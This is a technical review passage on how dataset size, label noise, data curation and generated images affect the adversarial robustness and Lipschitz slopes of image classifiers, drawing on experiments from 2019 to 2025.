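Uniform label noise, which affects every example with the same probability, is nearly the worst kind for an interpolating classifier. Paleka and Sanyal compared it with an adversary who chooses where to place the wrong labels. Suppose the adversary places 500 wrong labels in a dataset of 10,000 and makes half of all inputs vulnerable to attack. Uniform noise at the same 5% rate makes at least a quarter vulnerable, with 95% probability, if the attacker's perturbation budget doubles and the dataset grows to about 370,000.

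Paleka and Sanyal found that uniform label noise produced a higher adversarial risk than human labelling errors on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used versions of the datasets that paid annotators had relabelled, with error rates that *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (2024) gives as 9.03% and 40.20%. They trained ResNet34 networks until the networks fitted these labels, the original labels, or labels with uniform noise at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

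Human labelling errors may do less harm than uniform noise partly because people mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours. Paleka and Sanyal found that the images people mislabelled were less typical than average, and analysed a simple model of this. Suppose that half the data consist of 100 common kinds of input and half of 100,000 rare kinds, that each kind fills an interval of length 0.5, and that an adversary can move an input by up to 0.1. With 20,000 examples and 5% uniform noise, about 41% of inputs have a mislabelled example within that distance. If the same number of errors falls only on rare kinds, the figure is about 0.2%. This protection is lost in a large enough dataset. With 20 million examples, the rare kinds also contain many wrong labels, and the figure rises to about 48%.

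Human errors are also partly predictable. A network tends to predict some wrong labels even when the image is missing from its training set. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found that such labels were more common among human errors than among artificial ones. For example, people often labelled certain deer as horses. Because these errors follow a pattern, a network can fit them without making an exception for each image.

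### Varying the number of examples

None of these image experiments increased n at a fixed noise rate, which would directly test whether more noisy data makes a network less robust. In Paleka and Sanyal's theorem, doubling the noise rate has the same effect as doubling n, because both double the number of wrong labels. For a real network the effects differ, because a larger dataset also adds correct labels to learn from. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) varied n and the noise rate in separate experiments, using 100 to 4,000 examples of a simplified MNIST in one and shuffling 0% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels in the other.

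A simulation by Peng and Yang comes closest to a direct test. They predicted a number from a single input between −2 and 2, using 80, 150 or 300 training points and a fixed noise variance of 0.5. The table gives the median squared error for one of their three true functions with 80 points.

| Method | Fit to the noisy labels | Error without attack | Error at a budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Smooths over the noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
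| Same, adjusted at the training points | Within 0.91 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, adjusted at the training points | Within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with unlimited weight at each point | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Single nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first four methods are about equally accurate without an attack, but closer fits have larger errors under attack. Peng and Yang proved that a loose fit adds no error under attack, up to constant factors, if the allowed distance from each label grows like √(log n), because the noise then rarely exceeds that distance. For a close fit, the added error at first grows in proportion to nρ^d, the typical number of training points within an attacker's reach.

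Peng and Yang report that their simulations support the "curse of sample size". For the single nearest neighbour, a direct calculation that ignores the slope of the true function and the ends of the interval gives an expected error, at an attack budget of 0.05, of about 1.0 with 80 points, 1.3 with 150 and 1.7 with 300. The error without an attack stays at 0.5. However, the inputs here have only one dimension, where points crowd together fastest as the sample grows.

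## Ordinary training on larger datasets, 2019–2025

Most neural networks learn only from unaltered inputs, and nothing in their training rewards smoothness. Robust accuracy is a poor measure of how such networks respond to more data because it is often zero at the usual perturbation budget, as Yang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Two other measurements are more informative. When networks are trained on subsets of different sizes, their slope rises with more data. When networks trained on very different amounts of data are tested with weaker attacks, the attacks succeed less often against those trained on more.

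### Slopes on growing subsets of MNIST1D

Grigory Khromov and Sidak Pal Singh measured slopes in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* using MNIST1D, a small dataset inspired by MNIST in which each input is a list of 40 numbers. They trained the same network on random subsets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and on the full training set of 4,000, repeating each training run with four different random seeds. The network had one hidden layer of 256 neurons. It had 12,800 parameters in total, at least three times the number of training examples in every case.

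Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is intractable in general, so Khromov and Singh computed lower and upper bounds. The lower bound is the steepest slope at any training input. The upper bound is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. The true constant may be much smaller than the upper bound if the layers stretch different directions. They also recorded the average slope over the training inputs.

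All three estimates rose with the number of examples, n. Khromov and Singh fitted a straight line to each and reported slopes of 0.53 for the upper estimate, 0.37 for the lower and 0.36 for the average. The fits almost certainly used logarithmic axes, which would make the slopes exponents, with the lower estimate growing like n^0.37. Khromov and Singh used logarithmic axes for similar fits elsewhere and describe this trend as slower than linear. On ordinary axes, a slope of 0.37 would mean that the lower estimate rose by about 1,400 between 100 and 4,000 examples, but for one such network it was only about 19 after 50,000 passes through the full dataset.

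The table compares the measured exponents with the theoretical ones, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Quantity | Exponent of n | Growth from 100 to 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Upper estimate | 0.53 | 7.1 times |
| Lower estimate | 0.37 | 3.9 times |
| Average slope | 0.36 | 3.8 times |
| Law of robustness, fixed number of parameters | 0.5 | 6.3 times |
| Curse of big data, 40 dimensions | 0.025 | 1.1 times |
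| Exact fit to random labels, 40 dimensions | 0.05 | 1.2 times |

### Too few parameters or too little space

The measured growth is much closer to the √(n/p) pattern, in which a fixed number of parameters p has to fit a growing number of examples, than to the n^(1/d) pattern of crowding. Crowding could produce an exponent of 0.37 only if the data varied in about 2.7 directions, or 5.4 if the network had to fit random labels exactly. Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 directions for the original MNIST images. This makes crowding unlikely as the main cause, but doesn't rule it out, because MNIST1D is a different dataset and might have a lower dimension.

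The match with the law of robustness is weaker than it looks, though, because the exponent nearest to 1/2 comes from the upper estimate, the less reliable of the two bounds. Khromov and Singh checked both bounds on a two-dimensional problem with 45 training points, where they could search the whole input space. The steepest slope among a million sampled points was 144, while the lower estimate was 136 and the upper estimate was 389. The upper estimate is almost meaningless for deep networks. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the lower one. The true exponent on MNIST1D is therefore probably nearer to 0.37.

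The law of robustness does not quite predict an exponent of 1/2 here either. With 40 dimensions and 12,800 parameters, √(nd/p) exceeds 1 only above 320 examples, ignoring constants. Below that number, a smooth fit may be possible, and the law does not predict that the slope will rise.

Both theorems also concern functions that fit noisy labels with error below the noise level, but Khromov and Singh added no label noise in this experiment. With correct labels, the slope can still grow with n, but only where two classes meet. Both theorems give the slope of the smoothest possible fit, and training may produce a much steeper one.

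### Longer training as another cause

The larger subsets also gave each network more training. Each network updated its weights after every batch of up to 512 examples, so one pass through the data meant one update for subsets of 100 or 500 examples, two for 1,000 and eight for 4,000. Training lasted between 10,000 and 300,000 passes, and within that range it stopped once the gradient, which determines the size of the updates, was small enough.

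More updates make a network steeper even when the data stay the same. In a separate experiment, Khromov and Singh trained a network of this design on all 4,000 examples for 83,000 passes, and the lower estimate of its slope rose to 63 times its initial value. After the first 2,500 passes, the estimate grew roughly as the number of passes to the power 0.46. At that rate, eight times as many updates would multiply the slope by 2.6, compared with the 3.9-fold rise between 100 and 4,000 examples. If the networks made similar numbers of passes, much of the apparent effect of data could come from the additional updates.

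One reason for the growth is the loss function. Khromov and Singh used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's score and the others widens. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower this loss by scaling up all its scores, which scales up its slopes too. They saw similar growth with squared error, which penalises scores that overshoot their targets, so cross-entropy is not the whole explanation.

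Steepness also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Networks trained with Adam became much steeper than those trained with plain gradient descent, even when each had finished training.

### Wider networks and shuffled labels

Experiments by Khromov and Singh give better support for the role of parameters. They trained convolutional networks of increasing width on the same 50,000 CIFAR-100 images, grouped into 20 broad classes. The networks ranged from about 10,000 parameters to more than a million. Slopes and test loss both rose with width until the number of parameters roughly matched the number of images, then fell.

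The law of robustness suggests this pattern, in which the fitted function is steepest when the network has just enough parameters to fit the labels. Adding data to a network of fixed size moves it along the same curve in the opposite direction from adding parameters, towards the peak in steepness and eventually past it. The MNIST1D network still had 3.2 parameters per example on the full dataset, so it never reached the point where more data might have made it smoother.

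Khromov and Singh also trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. As the share of shuffled labels rose, slopes first increased and then decreased. Their explanation is that a network gets steeper as long as it can memorise the noise, but stops fitting the labels when there is too much of it. In the extreme case, where the labels are set by coin toss and the network is too small to memorise them, the best it can do is output zero everywhere, which has a slope of zero. The widest networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

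These results make a shortage of parameters the more plausible mechanism at this scale. They do not show how slopes change with n when the amount of training and the noise rate stay fixed, and the datasets are tiny by current standards.

### Attacks on 36 vision models

Zimmerli and colleagues looked at much larger datasets, testing 36 existing image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The models had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, and each had to sort photographs from the ImageNet validation set into its 1,000 classes.

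The attacks fall into six categories:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a semi-transparent pattern of circles laid over the image, at four opacities
- a more flexible family of geometric overlays in various colours
- alterations that use objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs
- ImageNet-C, a set of common corruptions of ImageNet photographs
- ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles, such as artistic renditions

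All of these test whether a model recognises an object in an image that looks noticeably different. They are not adversarial attacks in the sense used so far, because they have no perturbation budget and do not search for the worst change for a particular model. People cope well with such changes. Even under the heaviest overlay in the test, six participants choosing among ten classes identified more than 93% of the images on average.

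Zimmerli and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the attack. For some attacks they had only the altered images, so they estimated the rate from the drop in accuracy compared with a similar clean dataset. Where they could check these estimates, they were about 3 percentage points too low on average. This error is as large as the effect of ten times more data, but it was similar enough across models that it mostly didn't affect the comparison between them.

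Averaged over the six categories, the attack success rate followed

attack success (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(training images).

Ten times more data was thus associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points. The formula gives 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion. In a similar formula for model size, ten times more parameters were associated with a fall of 13.39 points. Prach and Lampert found that robustly trained networks also improve with the logarithm of the amount of data, measuring certified accuracy on subsets of CIFAR-10.

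### Separating data from model size

Larger models tend to learn from larger datasets. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sizes was 0.59 among the 36 models, so the first formula gives data some of the credit for model size. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together:

attack success (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters).

For models of equal size, ten times more data lowers attack success by 0.46 points, compared with 3.16 points when size is not held constant. At the lower rate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers attack success by only 2 points. The difference between the two estimates is what one would expect if models trained on ten times more data were about 1.6 times larger on average. By this account, about 85% of the apparent benefit of data comes from model size.

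Zimmerli and colleagues defend the simpler formula as a description of practice, since nobody trains a huge model on a small dataset. The simpler formula is reasonable for predicting how robust the next model will be, but it does not show what more data does to a given network. The joint formula is better for that.

But the joint formula doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size either, because the models also differ in architecture, image resolution, training method and type of data, and these differences go along with dataset size. The supervised models learned from at most 14 million labelled images, while the CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, had at least 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP models also classified ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet, while several others received a final layer trained on it. The average attack success was 34.3% for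 supervised models and 27.9% for those trained by contrasting images and captions, but the amount of data, the captions or the architecture could each explain the difference.

Data quality could bias the estimate in the other direction. If the largest datasets, gathered automatically from the web, are also the least carefully selected, their poor quality will hide some of the benefit of size. Consistent with this, CLIP models with the same architecture were almost always more robust when trained on larger datasets. Of the study's comparisons, this one comes closest to varying only the amount of data, although the datasets also differ in their sources and filtering.

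Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), whom Zimmerli and colleagues cite, showed that altering all the images in a dataset without changing their meaning can drastically change the robustness of a network trained on them. Two datasets of the same size may therefore produce networks that differ greatly in robustness.

### Curated data

The most robust model was DINOv2-G, with an average attack success rate of 10.3%. It was trained on a curated collection of 142 million unlabelled images. SigLIP models, which learn from images and text, were nearly as robust but used roughly 155 times more data. Zimmerli and colleagues concluded that data quality can matter more than quantity.

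The table sets three models against the two formulas.

| Model | Training images | Parameters | Predicted from data alone | Predicted from data and size | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million | 26 million | 36% | 42% | nearly 50% |
| Swinv2-L-384 | 14 million | 198 million | 33% | 30% | 16.8% |
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 1.14 billion | 30% | 20% | 10.3% |

DINOv2-G beats both predictions, which fits the idea that curation helps. However, Swinv2-L-384, which had ordinary supervised training on labelled ImageNet images, beats the joint prediction by about 14 points, compared with 10 for DINOv2-G. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute the strength of the Swin models to their architecture and training procedure. These could also explain DINOv2's results, since its training method differs from the other models' as much as its data do. A test of curation would need to train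 the same architecture with the same method on two datasets of equal size that differ in curation.

The effect of data is small compared with these deviations. According to the simple formula, lowering attack success by 10 points takes about 1,500 times more data, but choosing a different model of similar size can lower it by as much.

### Language models and fine-tuning

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) covers several classification tasks, model families and attacks. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust, and attackers who used more computation succeeded more often. However, larger models needed fewer examples to learn from adversarial training. Howe and colleagues varied model size and attacker effort, so their results are only indirect evidence of how more training text affects robustness.

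The amount of training also matters in fine-tuning, where a model trained on one dataset is trained further on another to adapt it to a new task. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports on 231 vision models fine-tuned by seven methods. Within the first three passes through the new data, adversarial robustness rose together with accuracy, peaked and then declined. The dataset stayed the same and only the training time grew. Comparing small and large datasets can therefore be misleading if the network trained on more data also receives more updates, as in the MNIST1D experiment.

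### How a steeper network can be harder to fool

A rising Lipschitz constant and a falling attack success rate do not contradict each other. These studies measured them on different networks, the Lipschitz constant on networks that took lists of 40 numbers as input and the attack success rate on networks that took photographs. The two trends could also occur together in a single network.

The Lipschitz constant describes only a network's steepest place, which may matter to very few inputs. Khromov and Singh found that the slope of residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 was moderate at most images and very high at a few. On MNIST1D, however, the average slope grew almost as fast as the largest one, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.37 respectively. The network became steeper nearly everywhere, so rare steep places cannot explain the rise in its Lipschitz constant.

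The guaranteed safe distance depends on m/L, the ratio of margin to slope, so the slope alone does not show whether that distance grows or shrinks with more data. For example, a two-class network with a slope of 10 and a typical margin of 2 has a safe distance of 0.2. At the measured exponent, ten times more data would raise the slope to about 23. If the margin grows to 6, the safe distance increases to 0.26 even though the network is more than twice as steep. If the margin grows only to 4, the safe distance shrinks to 0.17.

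Khromov and Singh give an example of how arbitrary the scale is. When they applied softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, to the outputs of a trained network, its estimated Lipschitz constant fell sharply. Softmax never changes which class ranks highest, so every input keeps its predicted class and every successful attack on the original network still succeeds.

The direction of the change to an image matters too. Suppose a network's score depends ten times as strongly on one feature as on another. A worst-case adversarial attack will use the first feature, while a colour shift or an overlay may affect only the second. If more data makes the network less sensitive to the second feature and more sensitive to the first, it will withstand more of the attacks Zimmerli and colleagues used but become easier to fool with a worst-case attack. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based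 attacks, which search for the most damaging direction, to future work.

Schmidt and colleagues found that robustness can require more training examples than clean accuracy does, which is a reason to expect worst-case robustness to lag behind. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, describes a later analysis of linear classifiers. In that analysis, the number of extra examples needed grows in proportion to the number of input features when the perturbation budget is close to the distance between the classes.

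The attack success rate counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it depends on which images those are. Suppose a model classifies 50 of 100 images correctly and an attack overturns 10 of those answers. The attack success rate is 20%, and robust accuracy, the share of all images still classified correctly under attack, is 40%. After training on more data, the model classifies 80 images correctly, including some difficult ones with small margins, and the attack overturns 24 of those answers. The attack success rate is now 30% and robust accuracy is 56%. More data can therefore raise both at once. If attack success falls while clean accuracy rises, robust accuracy improves by more than the fall in attack success alone would produce.

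## Robust training on larger datasets, 2019–2026

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist worst-case changes to its input, so it tests more directly than ordinary training whether extra data improves robustness. Since 2019, researchers have enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 images to hundreds of millions, first with unlabelled photographs and then with artificial images. The best accuracy against attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 brightness steps, the usual limit, rose from about 46% in 2018 to 74% in 2024. Better training methods and larger networks explain part of the rise, but experiments that changed little except the data also show large gains.

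### Unlabelled photographs

Schmidt and colleagues had proved that robustness can require more examples than clean accuracy, but left open whether the extra examples need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) independently showed that they mostly do not. Both used pseudo-labelling, in which a network trained in the ordinary way on the labelled images predicts a label for each unlabelled one. A second network is then adversarially trained on all the images, with the predictions treated as real labels. The first network may be easy to fool, but most of its predictions are right because nobody has altered the unlabelled images to fool it.

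In the earlier 10,000-coordinate example of Schmidt and colleagues' problem with normal noise, a classifier trained on one labelled example has a clean accuracy of over 99.9%. If that classifier labels 25 new examples, their average is practically the same as the average of 25 examples with true labels, so a classifier built from them has a robust accuracy of over 99.9% too. For this problem, Uesato and colleagues proved that one labelled example and a constant times ρ²√d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, where ρ is the perturbation budget and d is the number of coordinates.

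Pseudo-labelling works even when the guesses are poor. Let yᵢ be the true label of example i, ỹᵢ its pseudo-label and zᵢ the noise in its input. The learned weight vector is then

(1/m) Σ ỹᵢxᵢ = ( (1/m) Σ ỹᵢyᵢ ) · θ + (1/m) Σ ỹᵢzᵢ.

If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the first bracket is about 1/3. The vector still points along θ but is about a third as long, so the learner needs about nine times as many examples for the same precision. The pseudo-labels depend slightly on the noise, which adds a small bias, but in high dimensions this bias is negligible next to θ. Carmon and colleagues proved that when the labelled data give a clean error of about a third, the number of unlabelled examples needed is at most a constant factor larger than the number of labelled examples needed for the same result.

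Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to the CIFAR-10 training set from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Robust accuracy rose from 55.4% to 62.5% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. The first 100,000 images gave about half the gain. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset reached a clean accuracy of 96.4% but a robust accuracy of 0%, so the extra images improved robustness only when used with a training method designed for it.

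SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, allows a direct comparison of labelled and unlabelled data. Against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4 brightness steps, robust accuracy was 75.3% with 73,000 labelled images. It rose to 86.0% when 531,000 images were added without their labels, and to 86.4% when those images kept their labels.

Uesato and colleagues also varied the quality of the pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% wrong, it was 6.3 points higher than without the extra images. To explain this, they separate the errors a network makes on clean images from the additional errors that an attack causes. A typical adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 87% and a robust accuracy of 46%, so attacks added about three times as many errors as the network made on clean images.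 To reduce these added errors, the network has to predict the same label everywhere near an image, and it can learn this even from an image with the wrong label.

This result may still be consistent with the finding of Sanyal and colleagues that label noise makes networks much easier to attack. Their networks had memorised the wrong labels through ordinary training, whereas adversarially trained networks fit less of the noise.

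### Robust overfitting

Training longer on the same data can reduce robustness. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off, so researchers train for as long as they can. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarial training behaves differently. Robust accuracy on test images peaks, often soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, and then falls while robust accuracy on training images continues to rise, an effect they named robust overfitting. The table gives their results for perturbations in the maximum norm.

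| Dataset | Budget (brightness steps) | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test images, so their best figures slightly overstate robustness. Even so, plain adversarial training stopped when its robustness peaked did as well on CIFAR-10 as TRADES, the method that penalises changes in the network's output. Much of the apparent progress since 2018 had therefore come from stopping at the right time.

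Changing the size of the network, penalizing large weights, and altering training images in the usual ways, such as masking parts of them, did not remove the problem. Only adding unlabelled data beat early stopping, and it did so only at some points during training.

Robust overfitting comes from fitting a fixed dataset too closely, so it is not evidence that a larger dataset makes a network less robust. Later experiments with generated images showed that a larger dataset almost eliminates this overfitting.

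### Generated images

Suitable photographs are limited, and the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the collection because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues replaced the extra photographs with generated images. They trained an image generator on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, labelled its output with an ordinary classifier, and trained a robust network on a mixture of real and generated images. Robust accuracy reached 66.10%, compared with an earlier best of 57.14% without extra photographs and 65.87% with them.

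The gain is surprising because the generator was trained without any new photographs. Gowal and colleagues suggested that a robust network needs training images that differ from the originals, and cropping or flipping an image produces only a near copy. To test this, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million very blurry images from these distributions. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points when these images made up 20% of each training batch, but fell when they made up more than half. Diverse images can therefore improve robustness even if they are unrealistic.

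Better image generators helped much more. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared three generators by training the same kind of network with images from each. A diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step, raised robust accuracy by 6.29 points. Two older generators raised it by 1.55 and 1.07 points.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model and varied the number of generated images while keeping the network and the amount of training fixed. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

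| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The gap between the two columns, which measures robust overfitting, disappears at about 500,000 images. Beyond a million images, the gains are very small.

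The levelling off is partly a result of the design. Each of the 400 training passes used 35,000 generated images, so the network saw only about 14 million, and a pool of 50 million could hardly do better than one of that size. When Wang, Pang and colleagues used 20 million generated images and increased training from 400 to 2,400 passes, robust accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.3%. A larger network trained for 2,000 passes with 50 million generated images reached 70.69%. Without generated images, doubling training to 800 passes lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%.

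These experiments are also relevant to the curse of big data, which affects only functions that fit their training labels with error below the noise level. With no generated images, the training loss approached zero and robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. As the number of generated images grew, accuracy rose on test images but fell on training images, which means the network was moving away from the close fit that the theorem requires.

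### Scaling laws and the limit for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how network size, dataset size and image quality work together. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the formula

loss = E + A/p^α + B/n^β,

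where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The loss combines errors on clean and attacked test images. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. E is what remains when both are unlimited. Both E and B are larger for images of lower quality.

According to the fitted formula, more data of the same quality always lowers the loss, but by less each time. The most efficient use of additional computation with the best images is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, while with the worst images it is better to put more of it into the network.

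The law of robustness concerns networks that memorise noise. Some of the networks in the scaling study were trained on over ten images per parameter, and almost all the training runs used each image only once. The networks had little opportunity to memorise the labels of particular images, so neither the law of robustness nor the curse of big data is likely to have limited their robustness.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose efficient sizes and reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The table compares this with other results. Carmon and colleagues' figure was measured with a different attack and might be somewhat lower under AutoAttack.

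| Work | Extra images for CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 photographs | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The rows differ in more than the number of images. The 2023 network was more robust than the 2021 one despite using half as many generated images, mainly because the images were better. In 2024 a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% with the same amount of computation as the 2023 network, which had 267 million parameters and was too large for the amount of data it had.

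The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations to reach, roughly a billion times as many as the 2024 record. This prediction extends far beyond the measured range, but a small test with people gave a similar limit. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified. Assuming they would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

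Yang and colleagues had found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist at this perturbation budget. Both findings can be true, because such a classifier would have to keep labeling an altered picture of a horse "horse" even when people see a different animal, and no amount of natural data is likely to teach a network to do that.

### ImageNet and web-scale data

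Adversarial training takes many times more computation than ordinary training, so large experiments on ImageNet came later. The usual budget on ImageNet is 4 brightness steps, half the budget for CIFAR-10. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a robust accuracy of 38.61%, and *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 41.78%. Both used only the standard training set and improved the network or its training.

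*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) adversarially trained a network on DataComp-1B, a web collection of more than a billion captioned images. The network beat the previous robustness records by 11.4 points for perturbations in the maximum norm and 14.2 points in the Euclidean norm. It was also much larger than most networks in earlier work, so the gains do not measure the effect of data alone, but adversarial training still worked with a billion images.

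In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) increased both the number of generated images and the size of the network, and reported 71.54% on ImageNet, the highest figure in this line of work. It is directly comparable with the 2022 figures only if the budget was also 4 steps. Even with large datasets, the training loss began to oscillate and the network overfitted until the researchers changed the training procedure.

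Robustness gained through adversarial training may not extend to other kinds of image changes. When Zimmerli and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks, they became more robust to structural changes but not to changes in colour.

### A robust classifier that is too hard to learn

Prach and Lampert proved that robust learning can require far more data than in Schmidt and colleagues' problem, where the number of examples needed grows as √d. They constructed tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is trivial to learn, but the number of examples needed to learn a robust one is exponential in d.

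Each of the first d − 1 coordinates is −1 or 1 at random. A rule φ, chosen at random and then fixed, assigns a label to every possible pattern of these coordinates, so knowing the label of one pattern reveals nothing about any other. The last coordinate is the label times a very small number δ.

A classifier that uses only the sign of the last coordinate is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker with a budget of δ can set that coordinate to zero. The classifier must then rely on the other coordinates, which the attacker can hardly affect. Someone who knew φ could restore each of these to −1 or 1 and look up the label, achieving 100% robust accuracy. A learner with only the training examples must guess the label of every pattern missing from them.

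For a training set of size n, Prach and Lampert set d by rounding log₂ n up and adding 7. With 50,000 examples, d is 23 and there are 2^22 (about 4.2 million) patterns. The examples cover at most 1.2% of them, so any learning algorithm's robust accuracy, averaged over all rules φ, is at most about 50.6%.

The learner fails because it has too few examples, and more of them would steadily help. Smoothness is not a factor, because the patterns are the corners of a cube, where a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can fit any labels.

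A second theorem shows that an exponential number of examples is also enough when the inputs have coordinates between 0 and 1. If some classifier is perfectly robust to changes of up to δ in the maximum norm, then a single-neighbour classifier trained on

n ≥ 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

examples has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at a budget of δ/2. The brackets mean rounding up.

In the proof, any two inputs of different classes must be at least 2δ apart, or the perfect classifier could not be robust at both. If a test input has a training example within δ, that example must therefore have the same label. After a change of at most δ/2, the altered input is still within 1.5δ of that example and at least 1.5δ from every example of another class, so it keeps the right label (up to ties). To show that nearly every test input has such a neighbour, the proof divides the space into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes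 of side δ. If a box contains a share q of all inputs, the chance that a test input lands in it while no training example does is at most q·exp(−nq), which never exceeds 1/(en). Adding this bound over all boxes gives less than 1% when n meets the condition.

This same crowding causes the curse of big data, but here it makes the classifier robust because every label is correct and the classes are well separated. However, it requires an enormous number of examples, such as 370 billion in ten dimensions with δ = 0.1.

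### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Prach and Lampert then trained networks in which every layer, and therefore the whole network, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They measured certified robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs classified correctly with a margin large enough to guarantee that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. The budget was 36/255, or about 0.14, in the Euclidean norm.

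The experiments used subsets of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more passes through the smaller ones so that every network received the same amount of training. This avoids the problem in the MNIST1D experiment, where larger subsets also meant more updates. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed near chance for very small subsets, and on MNIST it leveled off near 100%. Between these extremes, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images. Training longer on the same images helped much less than adding new ones.

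One possible explanation involves the distance to the nearest training image, which shrinks like n^(−1/k) for n images of intrinsic dimension k. When ln n is well below k, this is approximately 1 − (ln n)/k. If accuracy improves steadily as this distance falls, it should therefore rise roughly linearly with ln n. Prach and Lampert estimated k at about 28 for CIFAR-10, so doubling the data brings the nearest image only about 2.4% closer. They also estimated that a nearest-neighbour classifier would need at least 10^31 images before typical neighbours were within a distance of about 1.

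These networks fit their training data while remaining smooth. A fully connected network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, trained for 3,000 passes without altered copies of the images, classified almost all 50,000 training images correctly, with certificates for changes of up to 1, seven times the usual budget. At 50,000 images, then, the smoothness limit does not prevent training from finding a function that is robust on the training images. That robustness does not carry over to new images, as certified accuracy on test images was much lower at every budget.

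The architecture does not prevent certified robustness either. A network of this kind reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy with one setting of the loss function, and 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy with another.

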